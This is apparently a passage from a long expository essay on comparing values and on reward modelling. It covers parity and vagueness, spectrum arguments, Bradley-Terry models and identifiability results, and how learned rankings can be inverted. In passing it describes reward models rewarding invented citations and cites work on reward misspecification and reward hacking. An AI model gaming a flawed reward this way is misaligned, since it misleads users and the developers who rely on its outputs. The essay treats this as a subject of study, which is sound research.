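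His account of vagueness explains why a small improvement to one option may not make it definitely better than another. A vague word has many admissible precise versions, and a claim that uses it is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Leaving is better than staying on some precise versions of "better" but worse on others. A slightly safer journey makes leaving better on some of those others, but not all, so leaving is still not definitely better.

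Broome also points out that the case for leaving seems to strengthen steadily as the journey gets safer. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better on a growing number of precise versions. If there were instead a range of journeys for which neither option was definitely better and the two were definitely not equal, the case for leaving would seem not to change across that range. He regards this as evidence for vagueness rather than proof. He once relied on a stronger principle, that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is unsettled whether Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, whose only preference among holiday destinations is for large countries over countries that are not large. Ireland is definitely not large and France is borderline, so Ireland is definitely not better than France. But France is not definitely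 better than Ireland, because it may not count as large either.

Chang replies that borderline cases don't feel like hard choices. If a man is borderline bald, we can reasonably settle the question by drawing an arbitrary line and calling him bald, but doing the same for Sartre's student would leave the real question open. This is a fair description of how such choices feel, but the difference may lie in the stakes, since nobody suffers if a man is wrongly called bald. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on the claim that vagueness rules out incommensurable items, and proposes a formal model that allows for both.

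No score is uniquely correct on any of these views. If Broome is right, each precise version of "better" could have its own score. If Chang or Raz is right, any single score misrepresents some pairs. But a single score need not reverse any true comparison. The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any incomplete, transitive ordering can be extended to a complete one without changing the pairs already in order. Scores of 5.0 for accounting, 5.1 for skydiving and 5.2 for better-paid accounting correctly rank the two accounting careers, which are the only pair with a definite order. They also place skydiving between the two, which is unwarranted but fairly harmless if the score is used only to pick an option, because the top-scoring option is never worse than another on the list. The greater loss is that the scores don't distinguish hard choices from easy ones, so people who see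 only the scores can't tell when to leave a choice to the person it affects.

### Could "better than" run in a circle?

An incomplete ordering can still be transitive. In the 1990s Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that even transitivity fails. Their spectrum argument, in one common version, begins with a year of torture. Next comes a slightly milder pain that lasts far longer, then a milder one that lasts far longer still, and so on down to a faint ache that lasts for millions of years. Three claims about this sequence seem true:

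- Each pain is worse than the one before it, because it is only slightly milder and lasts far longer.
- A finite number of such steps leads from the torture to the ache.
- The year of torture is worse than the ache, however long the ache lasts.

If "worse than" were transitive, the ache would be worse than the torture. Rachels and Temkin accept all three claims and conclude that "worse than" is not transitive. The pains would then form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. Voting can also produce cycles, but these come from disagreement between people, whereas a spectrum argument concerns what is better in itself.

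Temkin explained the cycle by suggesting that different considerations matter for different pairs. Duration matters a great deal when two pains are similarly intense, but it hardly matters between torture and a faint ache because the difference in intensity is so large. If the standard changes with the pair, the comparisons may not form a single ordering.

Broome has replied that transitivity is part of the meaning of comparative words. If each person in a series is taller than the last, the series cannot end with someone shorter than the first. Temkin's defenders can answer that height is a single measurement that stays the same whoever a person is compared with, and that goodness is not. The appeal to meaning is therefore weaker than it looks, although it puts the burden of proof on those who think "better" is an exception.

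A different reply is that the ache really is worse. People cannot imagine millions of years, so they may fail to add up a very long series of small harms. This is psychologically plausible, but many people still think the torture is worse after fully allowing for this failure, because they believe faint aches don't add up to torture at all.

It is also possible to reject one of the steps. Let i be the intensity of a pain and t its length in years, and suppose that

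badness = i × t/(1 + t)

If the badness of a pain is its intensity times t/(1 + t), where t is its duration in years, a year of torture at intensity 100 has a badness of 50. A pain of intensity 60 is worse if it lasts more than five years, but a pain of intensity 50 or less is never worse, because t/(1 + t) never reaches 1. The torture is therefore worse than the faint ache, however long the ache lasts. "Worse than" is transitive, and a single score represents it. This score contradicts the claim that a much longer pain is worse at every step. In 2003 Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve made a related point by comparing the spectrum argument to Zeno's paradox. Even if some slightly milder and longer pain is always worse, the reductions in intensity might shrink so quickly that the sequence never reaches a faint ache.

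It is hard to believe that a small drop in intensity could matter so much that no length of time makes up for it, and the choice of 50 in the example is arbitrary. The reply is easier to accept if it is vague where the step fails, or if several neighbouring pains are on a par, because then the whole break need not fall between a single pair. Keeping transitivity in this way has a drawback, but giving it up seems worse, since in a circular ranking every option is worse than some other and none is the best choice.

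### What a correct order leaves out

Even if the ordering is complete and transitive and the scores match it exactly, they don't show why anything ranks where it does. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who values a flu vaccination only because it makes flu less likely. A score can rank being vaccinated above being unvaccinated, and avoiding flu above catching it, but it can't express that she values the vaccination for the sake of avoiding flu.

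His proposal is to compute the value of an outcome from what it leads to. The value is whatever the outcome is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose catching flu has a value of −10 for Miriam, avoiding it has a value of 0, and vaccination lowers her chance of flu from 40 to 10 percent. If vaccination has no value in itself, its value to her is

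(−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.4) = 3

If Miriam turns out to be immune to flu, vaccination makes no difference and its value falls to 0. A system that stored only the score of 3 would keep recommending the vaccine. If it also represented that she values the vaccine as a way to avoid flu, it would stop recommending it and could predict that she would value other ways of avoiding flu.

Reward models have the same problem because the comparisons they learn from also omit the raters' reasons. If raters prefer responses with citations because citations let them check the claims, the model may reward invented citations as much as real ones until its training data includes a comparison that counts against them.

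An ordering also doesn't show whether any of the responses in it is good enough. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that scores trained on comparisons show only relative preference, which makes it hard to set a trusted threshold for accepting a response. The best of sixteen answers about a medicine may still be dangerous, and a developer who wants the assistant to decline in that case needs a minimum standard as well as an ordering.

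### Using several scores

One remedy is to give each response a separate score for each value and put off combining them. Suppose a candid response scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, while a gentle one scores 4 and 7. If one response ranks above another only when it scores at least as high on both values and higher on at least one, neither of these ranks above the other. Raising the candid response's kindness to 3.1 makes it better than before but still not better than the gentle one, so two scores can represent the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

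This rule leaves too many pairs unranked, however. A response with 100 for honesty and 2.9 for kindness would not rank above one with scores of 1 and 3. A better rule allows a range of weights and ranks one response above another if it scores higher under every weight in the range. Suppose honesty's weight runs from 0.4 to 0.6, with kindness taking the rest. The candid response scores lower than the gentle one at one end, by 5.0 to 5.8, and higher at the other, by 6.0 to 5.2, so that pair remains unranked. The response with 100 for honesty now ranks above the one with 1. Each weight can correspond to one of Broome's precise versions of "better", but the range can equally represent incomparability or parity, so it does not settle which of the three accounts is right.

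Best-of-N sampling still has to pick one response, and reinforcement learning still needs a single number as its reward. Developers often produce that number by adding up separate scores. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the UltraFeedback dataset with a quality score that is a weighted combination of a response's marks for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well it expresses its confidence. The weights set exchange rates between these qualities, as in the insurance form. Meta used a rule closer to a priority ordering for Llama 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score if the developers had tagged the prompt as potentially unsafe or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

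A rule that treats small differences as ties can look sensible and still produce a cycle. Suppose a developer treats honesty scores within one point of each other as equal and then goes by kindness. Three responses score 5.0, 4.4 and 3.8 for honesty and 1, 2 and 3 for kindness. The second beats the first on kindness, and the third beats the second on kindness, but the first beats the third on honesty because they differ by 1.2 points. Rounding honesty to whole points before comparing prevents the cycle, but then a tiny difference in honesty decides the comparison whenever it crosses a rounding boundary.

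### Score distributions and ranges

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each of a finite set of ratings. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is then the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from B's. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every distribution has the same fixed shape. The method also lets developers train on labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which gives the ratings some absolute meaning. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier models on benchmarks for reward models.

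A distribution of ratings contains more information than its average. A response that half the raters love and half hate can have two peaks, while one that everyone finds passable has a single peak in the middle. Comparing distributions can also produce cycles. Suppose response A is equally likely to receive a rating of 2, 4 or 9, B a rating of 1, 6 or 8, and C a rating of 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations. All three average 5, so ranking by average gives a three-way tie, while ranking by the chance of winning gives a cycle. The distributions alone do not determine which of these rules to follow, and a third rule, which picks the response with the highest minimum rating, would choose C.

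The spread of a distribution is also ambiguous, since it might reflect a model's uncertainty or disagreement between raters. Neither is the same as parity, which is supposed to remain when one fully informed person makes the judgement. A simpler proposal gives each item a range of values and ranks one item above another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no such representation is compatible with parity.

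Ranges cannot represent the comparison between accounting and skydiving if a small improvement to either career makes it better than it was but not better than the other. Better-paid accounting ranks above accounting, so the bottom of its range must be higher than the top of accounting's. It does not rank above skydiving, so the bottom of its range must be no higher than the top of skydiving's. The top of skydiving's range is therefore higher than the top of accounting's. The same reasoning about a slightly improved skydiving career shows the opposite, which is a contradiction. A set of weights avoids this contradiction because each career can improve on one value without overtaking the other career under every weight.

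### Allowing ties or "no ranking"

Standard training treats every pair as having a winner. Guo and colleagues found a pair in UltraFeedback in which both answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois had a quality score of 8.5, yet one carried the label "preferred". They add ties to the Bradley-Terry model by requiring a response to win by a margin α. If d is the gap between the two scores, the probabilities are

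P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(second preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + α))

P(tie) = 1 − P(first preferred) − P(second preferred)

The researchers set α to 0.5. Two responses with equal scores then each have a 38 percent chance of winning, with a 24 percent chance of a tie. When the scores differ by 1.1, the higher-scoring response has a 65 percent chance of winning and the other 17 percent, with a 19 percent chance of a tie. In tests on two language models, with ties making up 0 to 30 percent of the training pairs, their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO. The accuracy test on data like the training set used only pairs with a clear winner, so it shows that learning from ties helps with such pairs but provides little evidence about whether the model recognises ties.

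With α at 0.5, a tie is never the most likely of the three results, even when the scores are equal; the margin would have to be above about 0.69. A more important problem for hard choices is that each response still has only one score. Calling every pair within a fixed margin a tie amounts to giving all responses ranges of the same width, which leads to the contradiction about the two careers. Ties suit responses that are equally good or nearly so, such as two correct answers in different words.

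A separate "no ranking" label would let raters record that two responses are not equally good but that neither is better, and a model with a range of weights could predict that label. A system that has to act would still need a rule for choosing among the options that no other option beats. It could pick one at random, follow a default, or describe the options and ask the user. Asking seems best when the choice is important and the user has time.

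Picking freely can go wrong over a series of choices. Someone with an accounting career might swap it for skydiving, then later swap skydiving for the same accounting career at a lower salary. Neither swap is for something worse, but together they leave that person worse off. A rule against taking anything worse than an option already given up would prevent this. To follow it, the system would have to keep a record of earlier choices, because whether an option is allowed would depend on what the person had already given up.

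## What comparisons reveal about order and strength

In the simplest case, the correct ordering is complete, transitive and represented by a set of true scores. Suppose a single rater knows this ordering and, apart from occasional slips, picks the response with the higher true score. A developer who sees only the picks can probably recover the order of the responses. Recovering how far apart their true scores are is harder, and impossible with some kinds of data.

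### Recovering the order

Sun and colleagues define order-consistency as a condition on any two items, where an item is a prompt together with a response. If r is the true score and r̂ the learned one, the condition is

(r̂₁ − r̂₂) × (r₁ − r₂) > 0

The product is positive only when both differences have the same sign, which means the learned scores put the two items in their true order. Equivalently, some strictly increasing function turns the true scores into the learned ones. True scores of 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 4 and 9, or 1, 2 and 1,000.

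Sun and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the rater's probability of picking the better response rises from one half towards one as the gap between the true scores grows. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this assumption, as does an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which uses the bell curve instead of the logistic function. The assumption rules out pairs that the rater gets wrong more often than right.

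That restriction makes the order recoverable. If the rater is right 60 percent of the time on a close pair, a reward model matches 60 percent of the picks if it orders the pair correctly and 40 percent if it reverses them. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so with unlimited picks, the order that matches the most picks is the true one, even if the rater is careless.

The theorem that Sun and colleagues prove covers reward models that fall short of the best possible fit. Choose two numbers, ε below 0.15 and δ below 1. The theorem has two conditions:

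- The reward model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the rater's picks.
- On all but a fraction κ of pairs, the rater is right with probability at least ε + √(ε² + 1 − 3ε).

The reward model then orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.2, the theorem requires the model to agree with 99 percent of the picks and the rater to be right 97.3 percent of the time. If κ is zero, it guarantees that at least 60 percent of pairs are in the right order. Under the same conditions, a simpler argument guarantees at least 96.3 percent, because the model can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the pick or the pick is wrong, which together happen on at most 3.7 percent of pairs.

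A more serious limitation is that the theorem always requires agreement above 85 percent. Sun and colleagues calculate that if true scores followed a bell curve, picks would be correct 67.5 percent of the time in the noisiest of four settings and 84.3 percent in the least noisy. Even a reward model that put every pair in the right order would agree with the picks only that often, so it would fail the condition. The InstructGPT reward models, at about 72 percent, also fell well short. The better reason to expect a correct order is that, under this assumption about errors, the true order fits the picks best.

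Order-consistency is enough for best-of-N sampling. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives its results on best-of-N from the ranking of the scores alone, so they hold under any rescaling that preserves their order. But a reward model can order most pairs correctly and still choose badly. For example, a model might rank 100 responses perfectly except for putting the worst one first. It would order 98 percent of the pairs correctly, but pick the worst response when choosing among all 100. Drawing more responses moves the choice towards the top of the model's ranking, so mistakes there matter more as N grows.

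Rounding can also erase part of the order. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) reports experiments with scores stored in the bfloat16 format, where on average only 6 to 40 percent of the scores in a prompt's pool of responses were distinct. Best-of-N then has to break ties between responses that exact scores might have separated.

### When the order is not enough

Consider an AI agent repairing a damaged disk. In outcome A it recovers every file, in B it recovers nearly all of them, and in C it destroys the lot. The true scores are 10, 9 and 0. A reward model has learned 10, 1 and 0, which is order-consistent. The agent can use a safe tool that leads to B for certain, or a risky tool that leads to A or C with equal probability. The average scores are:

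| | Safe tool (B for certain) | Risky tool (A or C, even odds) |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 9 | 5 |
| Learned scores | 1 | 5 |

At even odds, the safe tool is better by the true scores, but an agent that maximises the learned scores will use the risky tool. By the true scores, the risky tool is worth using only if its chance of full recovery is above 90 percent, while by the learned scores 10 percent is enough.

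This example also shows what a gap between true scores means. B's score of 9 means that B is exactly as good as a 90 percent chance of A and a 10 percent chance of C. So if the value of a gamble is its average score, an ordering that covers gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes also determines the relative sizes of the gaps. Someone who thinks values have an order but no strengths has to explain how to choose between the two tools.

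A similar problem arises in training a chatbot, because training that improves its responses to some prompts can make others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two language models on three prompts. The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second is better by 0.2 on each of the other two. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, although the first is far better overall.

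They prove that no training algorithm can always find the best model from such wins alone:

1. Take two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt, but disagree about which prompt matters more.
3. Both developers would label every comparison identically, so an algorithm would give them the same model.
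4. They prefer different models, so the algorithm fails at least one of them.

The proof concerns the worst case, so an algorithm could still choose well most of the time. But the trade-offs it relies on occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO training run and found that the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the examples was higher at the end than at the start.

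### What each kind of comparison leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of what can be learned about a reward function from data. A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much is collected. The data are still good enough for a given purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result, such as the same best policy.

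Their setting is an agent that earns a reward at each step, with later rewards counting for a little less. A rater compares trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, by their total reward. Three changes to the rewards leave the order of complete trajectories as it was:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Formally, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is the size of the bonus and γ the discount rate. Over a complete trajectory these terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. If all starting states have the same Φ, every total shifts by the same amount.
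- *Masking* changes the rewards for steps that the agent can never take.

What else can change without affecting the data depends on the kind of comparison:

| Comparisons of complete trajectories | Changes that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Without errors | Scaling, shaping and masking, and possibly others, such as turning 10, 9, 0 into 10, 1, 0 |
| With logistic errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model | Shaping and masking |
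| Between lotteries, without errors | Scaling, shaping and masking |

A lottery here is a gamble over trajectories, as with the risky tool. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices between lotteries determine their utilities up to scaling and an added constant, and Skalse and colleagues extend this result to rewards.

None of the three listed changes affects which policy is best, so comparisons between lotteries or comparisons with logistic errors are enough to find it. Comparisons with neither lotteries nor errors are not enough when actions have uncertain results. Scaling does matter if a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength β. Not knowing the scale matters little in practice, because developers have to choose β anyway.

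Another kind of change to the rewards is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. A reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails has the same average as a reward of 5 for either, so both schemes call for the same policy. If the coin later always lands tails, the action is worth 0 under the first scheme and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that a skilled agent's demonstrations would look the same under both schemes. Comparisons are better evidence here, because a rater comparing heads with tails would prefer heads under the first scheme and have no preference under the second.

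For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of scores rank all policies alike if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt. The constant can differ between prompts, but the multiple must be the same. Error-free comparisons between responses to the same prompt would fit equally well if that prompt's scores were multiplied by 100, so they don't determine how to trade off a better response to one prompt against a worse response to another.

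A rater who makes mistakes can reveal more about the strength of preferences than one who never does. An infallible rater always picks A over B and B over C, whether their true scores are 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. A rater with logistic errors picks A over B 73 percent of the time in the first case and 99.99 percent in the second. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data, in which the rater judges every pair many times.

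### Reading strength from agreement

The Bradley-Terry model turns choice frequencies into gaps. If p is the share of picks that go to the preferred response, then

gap = log(p / (1 − p))

If a rater picks one response over another 73 percent of the time, the gap between them is 1. For a gap of 9, as between B and C, the rater is expected to pick the lower-scoring response about once in 8,100 comparisons, and for a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. No one collects enough comparisons to tell these rates apart. Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, which isn't enough to give a frequency. The reward model has to estimate one by pooling pairs it treats as similar.

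Frequencies also depend on how careful the rater is. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that multiplying the scores and the level of noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. If the rater is equally careful throughout, the noise level only rescales the scores. But if the rater checks medical answers slowly and judges style in a hurry, the learned score gaps will be too wide for medicine relative to style.

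The distribution of the errors also affects the measured gaps. If the errors follow Thurstone's bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the higher-valued option wins 84 percent of comparisons when the true gap is 1 and 99.87 percent when it is 3. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these shares into gaps of 1.7 and 6.6, so the larger gap becomes about four times the smaller one instead of three. In such cases there may be no scores that reproduce all the frequencies, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting scores then depend on which pairs the developer sampled.

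The way developers assemble pairs can have a larger effect. A common method is to draw N responses, label the best one "chosen" and pair it with a rejected response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if the rejected response is an independent draw, the learned scores keep the true ranking but their values depend on N. If u is the share of all responses that a given response beats, its learned score is (N − 1) × log u, plus a constant. The gap between a response that beats 80 percent of the others and one that beats 40 percent is 0.7 when N is 2 and 10.4 when N is 16, even though the rater and the two responses are the same and the rater may have made no mistakes.

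Even with perfect data collection, agreement may show how easy a difference is to see instead of how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. If nearly every pick favours the corrected version in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives the corrections the same importance. It can also reverse their importance. If the rater notices a wrong dosage only 60 percent of the time and a misspelling 99 percent, the score gap is 0.4 for the dosage and 4.6 for the spelling.

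How often a rater picks one option over another is a better guide to strength of preference when nothing relevant is hidden. If someone hesitates between two cups of tea, the cups probably taste about equally good to them. Frequency is less reliable for many conflicts between values, because the harm in one response may not be evident from the text. When several raters make the picks, a split may also reflect disagreement among them rather than the strength of anyone's preference.

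Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers directly how strong their preferences are. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Anecdotally, this took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing the better response. One labeler put a value of 6.34 on replacing "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, with a proper answer about data structures. The value for replacing one acceptable explanation of "nuclear family" with another was 0.13.

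In one experiment, labelers also compared two models that differed on just three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the stated payments favoured a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum trained full chatbots, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6 percent for payment training and 51.1 percent for DPO. Weighting the cases by payment widened the difference to 56.7 against 52.8 percent, while DPO did better on questions of style. The method should shift priorities in this way, although the weights come from the same kind of judgement as the training data. The labelers also never paid the amounts they stated, and a labeler who overlooks a wrong dosage will offer nothing to correct it.

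*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers how strong a preference is from indirect signs, such as how quickly a rater decides. Fast decisions often indicate strong preferences, but some raters are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. The method therefore compares times only within a group, such as one rater's decisions, and trains the reward model to put a wider gap between two responses' scores when the decision was faster. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Like agreement, however, speed can reflect how easily people notice a difference rather than how much it matters, since they spot a misspelling faster than a wrong dosage.

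A rater could instead choose between gambles, such as B for certain or an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that enough such choices would determine the gaps in value between outcomes, up to scale, without relying on raters' mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum mention the idea as future work. It would be harder for raters, who would need to reason sensibly about probabilities as well as values.

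### Pairs that nobody compared

Sorting 1,000 responses takes more than 8,500 comparisons in the worst case, even if the rater makes no mistakes. A typical preference dataset with 1,000 responses has only 500 comparisons, so it leaves nearly all pairs uncompared.

Comparisons alone do not determine the order of pairs that never appear in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar's *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) expresses the training loss as a constant plus a weighted average of the reward model's errors, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared. A pair that never appears has zero weight, so two reward models can have the same loss and order that pair in opposite ways.

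The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the classical condition for avoiding this. In a graph with a point for each item and a line between any two items compared in the data, the lines must connect all the points into one group for the scores to be determined up to a shared constant. Otherwise, adding 5 to every score in one connected group and leaving the others alone would not change the predicted choice for any comparison in the data. When each response appears in only one comparison, every comparison is a separate group. Any order between groups then comes from the features the reward model uses to generalise, for example if it has learned to score cautious answers higher.

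How accurately a reward model learns an order from comparisons depends partly on the spacing of the true scores. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order but spaced the scores evenly. The reward model then ordered more pairs correctly, especially when it had few comparisons to learn from. Pairs whose scores had been close benefited most, because small errors in the learned scores can reverse a close pair.

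It also depends on whether the training comparisons cover the kinds of difference that matter later. The same researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback got 82 percent right. The model trained on SHP, another general dataset, got 78 percent, and those trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, got 74 and 75 percent. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of coverage from other differences, such as who did the labelling, but the result is consistent with reward models generalising poorly to conflicts they have rarely seen.

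Sometimes a third response links a pair. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if A is strongly preferred to C but only weakly to B, then B must rank above C. This inference needs the strengths as well as the order, and it can be fragile, as Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Their numbers fit a case in which raters choose an honest answer over an abusive one 99 percent of the time and a kind answer over the same abusive one 98 percent of the time. The data never compare the honest answer with the kind one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds for that pair are the ratio of the other two odds:

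(0.99/0.01) / (0.98/0.02) = 99/49 ≈ 2

The model should therefore prefer the honest answer 67 percent of the time. If training overshoots and the model learns 99.99 percent instead of 99, this rises to 99.5 percent. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96 percent, but their formula gives 99.5.) If it learns 98.01 percent, the preference drops to 50 percent, and at 97 percent the model prefers the kind answer. The order of honesty and kindness would then depend on a difference of one or two points between two nearly unanimous choices, and that difference might reflect only how easily raters spotted what was wrong with the abusive answer.

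## How a learned ranking can come out inverted

A ranking of 100 responses orders 4,950 pairs. In a full inversion, every pair is backwards, so the worst response comes first and the best last. In a partial inversion, only some class of pairs is backwards, such as pairs that set honesty against flattery. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "reward misspecification" for any learned reward that fails to preserve the true order, which covers both cases.

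A full inversion does more damage than a partial one if nobody notices it, but it is easier to notice and repair. A developer who knows that a ranking is either correct or fully inverted can check one pair whose order is beyond doubt and, if that pair is in the wrong order, multiply every score by −1. A ranking that inverts only 5 percent of pairs would pass 95 percent of such checks, and reversing all its scores would put the other 95 percent in the wrong order.

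A learned ranking can become inverted when a developer interprets raters' choices, when raters make those choices, when programmers write the training code, or when training pushes a policy towards unusual responses.

### Opposite values, same behaviour

To infer people's values from their actions, a developer needs an account of how values lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and returns a policy, or what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

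They define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its opposite:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

If p picks the best action by whatever reward function it receives, −p picks the worst. Now give −p the reversed values, −R. The minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Someone who wants R and pursues it competently acts the same in every situation as someone who wants the reverse of R and always picks the action that is worst by their own values.

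Their paper includes a poker hand that can serve as a single choice. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her opponent, Bob, has a better hand only if he holds the other two tens. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money already in the pot. She calls. Suppose that R gives calling a value of 1 and folding a value of 0, because she wants to win money and expects to:

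| Values | Call | Fold | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (wants to win) | 1 | 0 | p picks the higher | Call |
| −R (wants to lose) | −1 | 0 | −p picks the lower | Call |

She might also want to lose for a more ordinary reason, such as flattering Bob, and call because his confident betting has convinced her that he has the tens. Watching more hands could test this. If someone showed her Bob's cards and she called only when her hand was better, she would seem to want the money. But that conclusion assumes she does what she thinks will get her what she wants. Someone with planner −p and values −R would also call only with the better hand, so no number of further hands can rule out that combination.

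Choosing the simplest explanation that fits barely helps to distinguish a planner p and reward function R from their reversed versions, −p and −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding an instruction to reverse both turns a program for p and R into one for −p and −R, so the shortest programs for the two pairs are almost the same length.

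Simplicity can even favour explanations that nobody would accept. Suppose we have the shortest program that describes everything a person does. It takes only a little more code to add that the person values nothing, that they value exactly the action they take at each moment, or that they always choose the action they hate most. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these.

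A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, but they prove that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, provided that the programming language can express a reversal briefly.

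Hardly anyone would believe that Alice always does what she likes least. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of people's words and actions unless we take them to be mostly rational. The theorem is compatible with this, but it implies that we assume this rationality rather than infer it from the evidence. Asking Alice whether she wants to win would not help, because her answer is one more action, and taking it as sincere is another assumption about her planner. Examining her brain might help more if we could tell which parts estimate the cards and which respond to Bob's manner, but that would require knowing what each part represents.

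Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and conclude that any system that infers values must have some of them built in. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

Reward modelling builds one in by reading "chosen" as "better". The Bradley-Terry formula makes a rater more likely to pick the response with the higher score. A developer could write the opposite formula, in which the rater is more likely to pick the lower:

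P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

Reversing every score turns this formula back into the original. The two formulas therefore fit any set of comparisons with the same loss, but they produce exactly opposite rankings. The comparisons give no reason to prefer either formula, just as votes alone cannot show whether voters are better or worse than chance.

Developers have good grounds for the usual reading, but those grounds come from outside the comparisons. They tell raters to pick the better response, and they can check some of the picks. This route would produce a full inversion only if raters picked the worse response in nearly every kind of pair. A rating form with its scale labelled the wrong way round might cause that, but poor judgement is very unlikely to. The usual reading is more likely to fail on some kinds of pair and hold on the rest.

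### When small errors stay small

Even if raters usually pick the better response, their mistakes may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much harm this kind of mismatch can do. A person demonstrates a task, and a learner infers the reward by assuming that people take better actions with higher probability, but the person's actual behaviour differs slightly from this model.

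Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In a simplified version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner must infer whether they prefer larger or smaller numbers. The person picks 0.9, so the learner infers that they prefer larger ones. But suppose people who prefer small numbers are a billion times more likely than the learner assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, this affects fewer than one in a thousand of their choices, so the learner's model still describes them almost perfectly. Yet the choice of 0.9 is then overwhelming evidence that this person prefers small numbers, which is the reverse of the order the learner inferred.

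The example is contrived, because the quirk has to fall on exactly the action that appears in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and their second result gives a condition that rules it out. If the condition holds with strength c,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it

If a condition called strong log-concavity holds, halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The condition roughly means that preferences respond steadily to rewards. For example, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. The researchers found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

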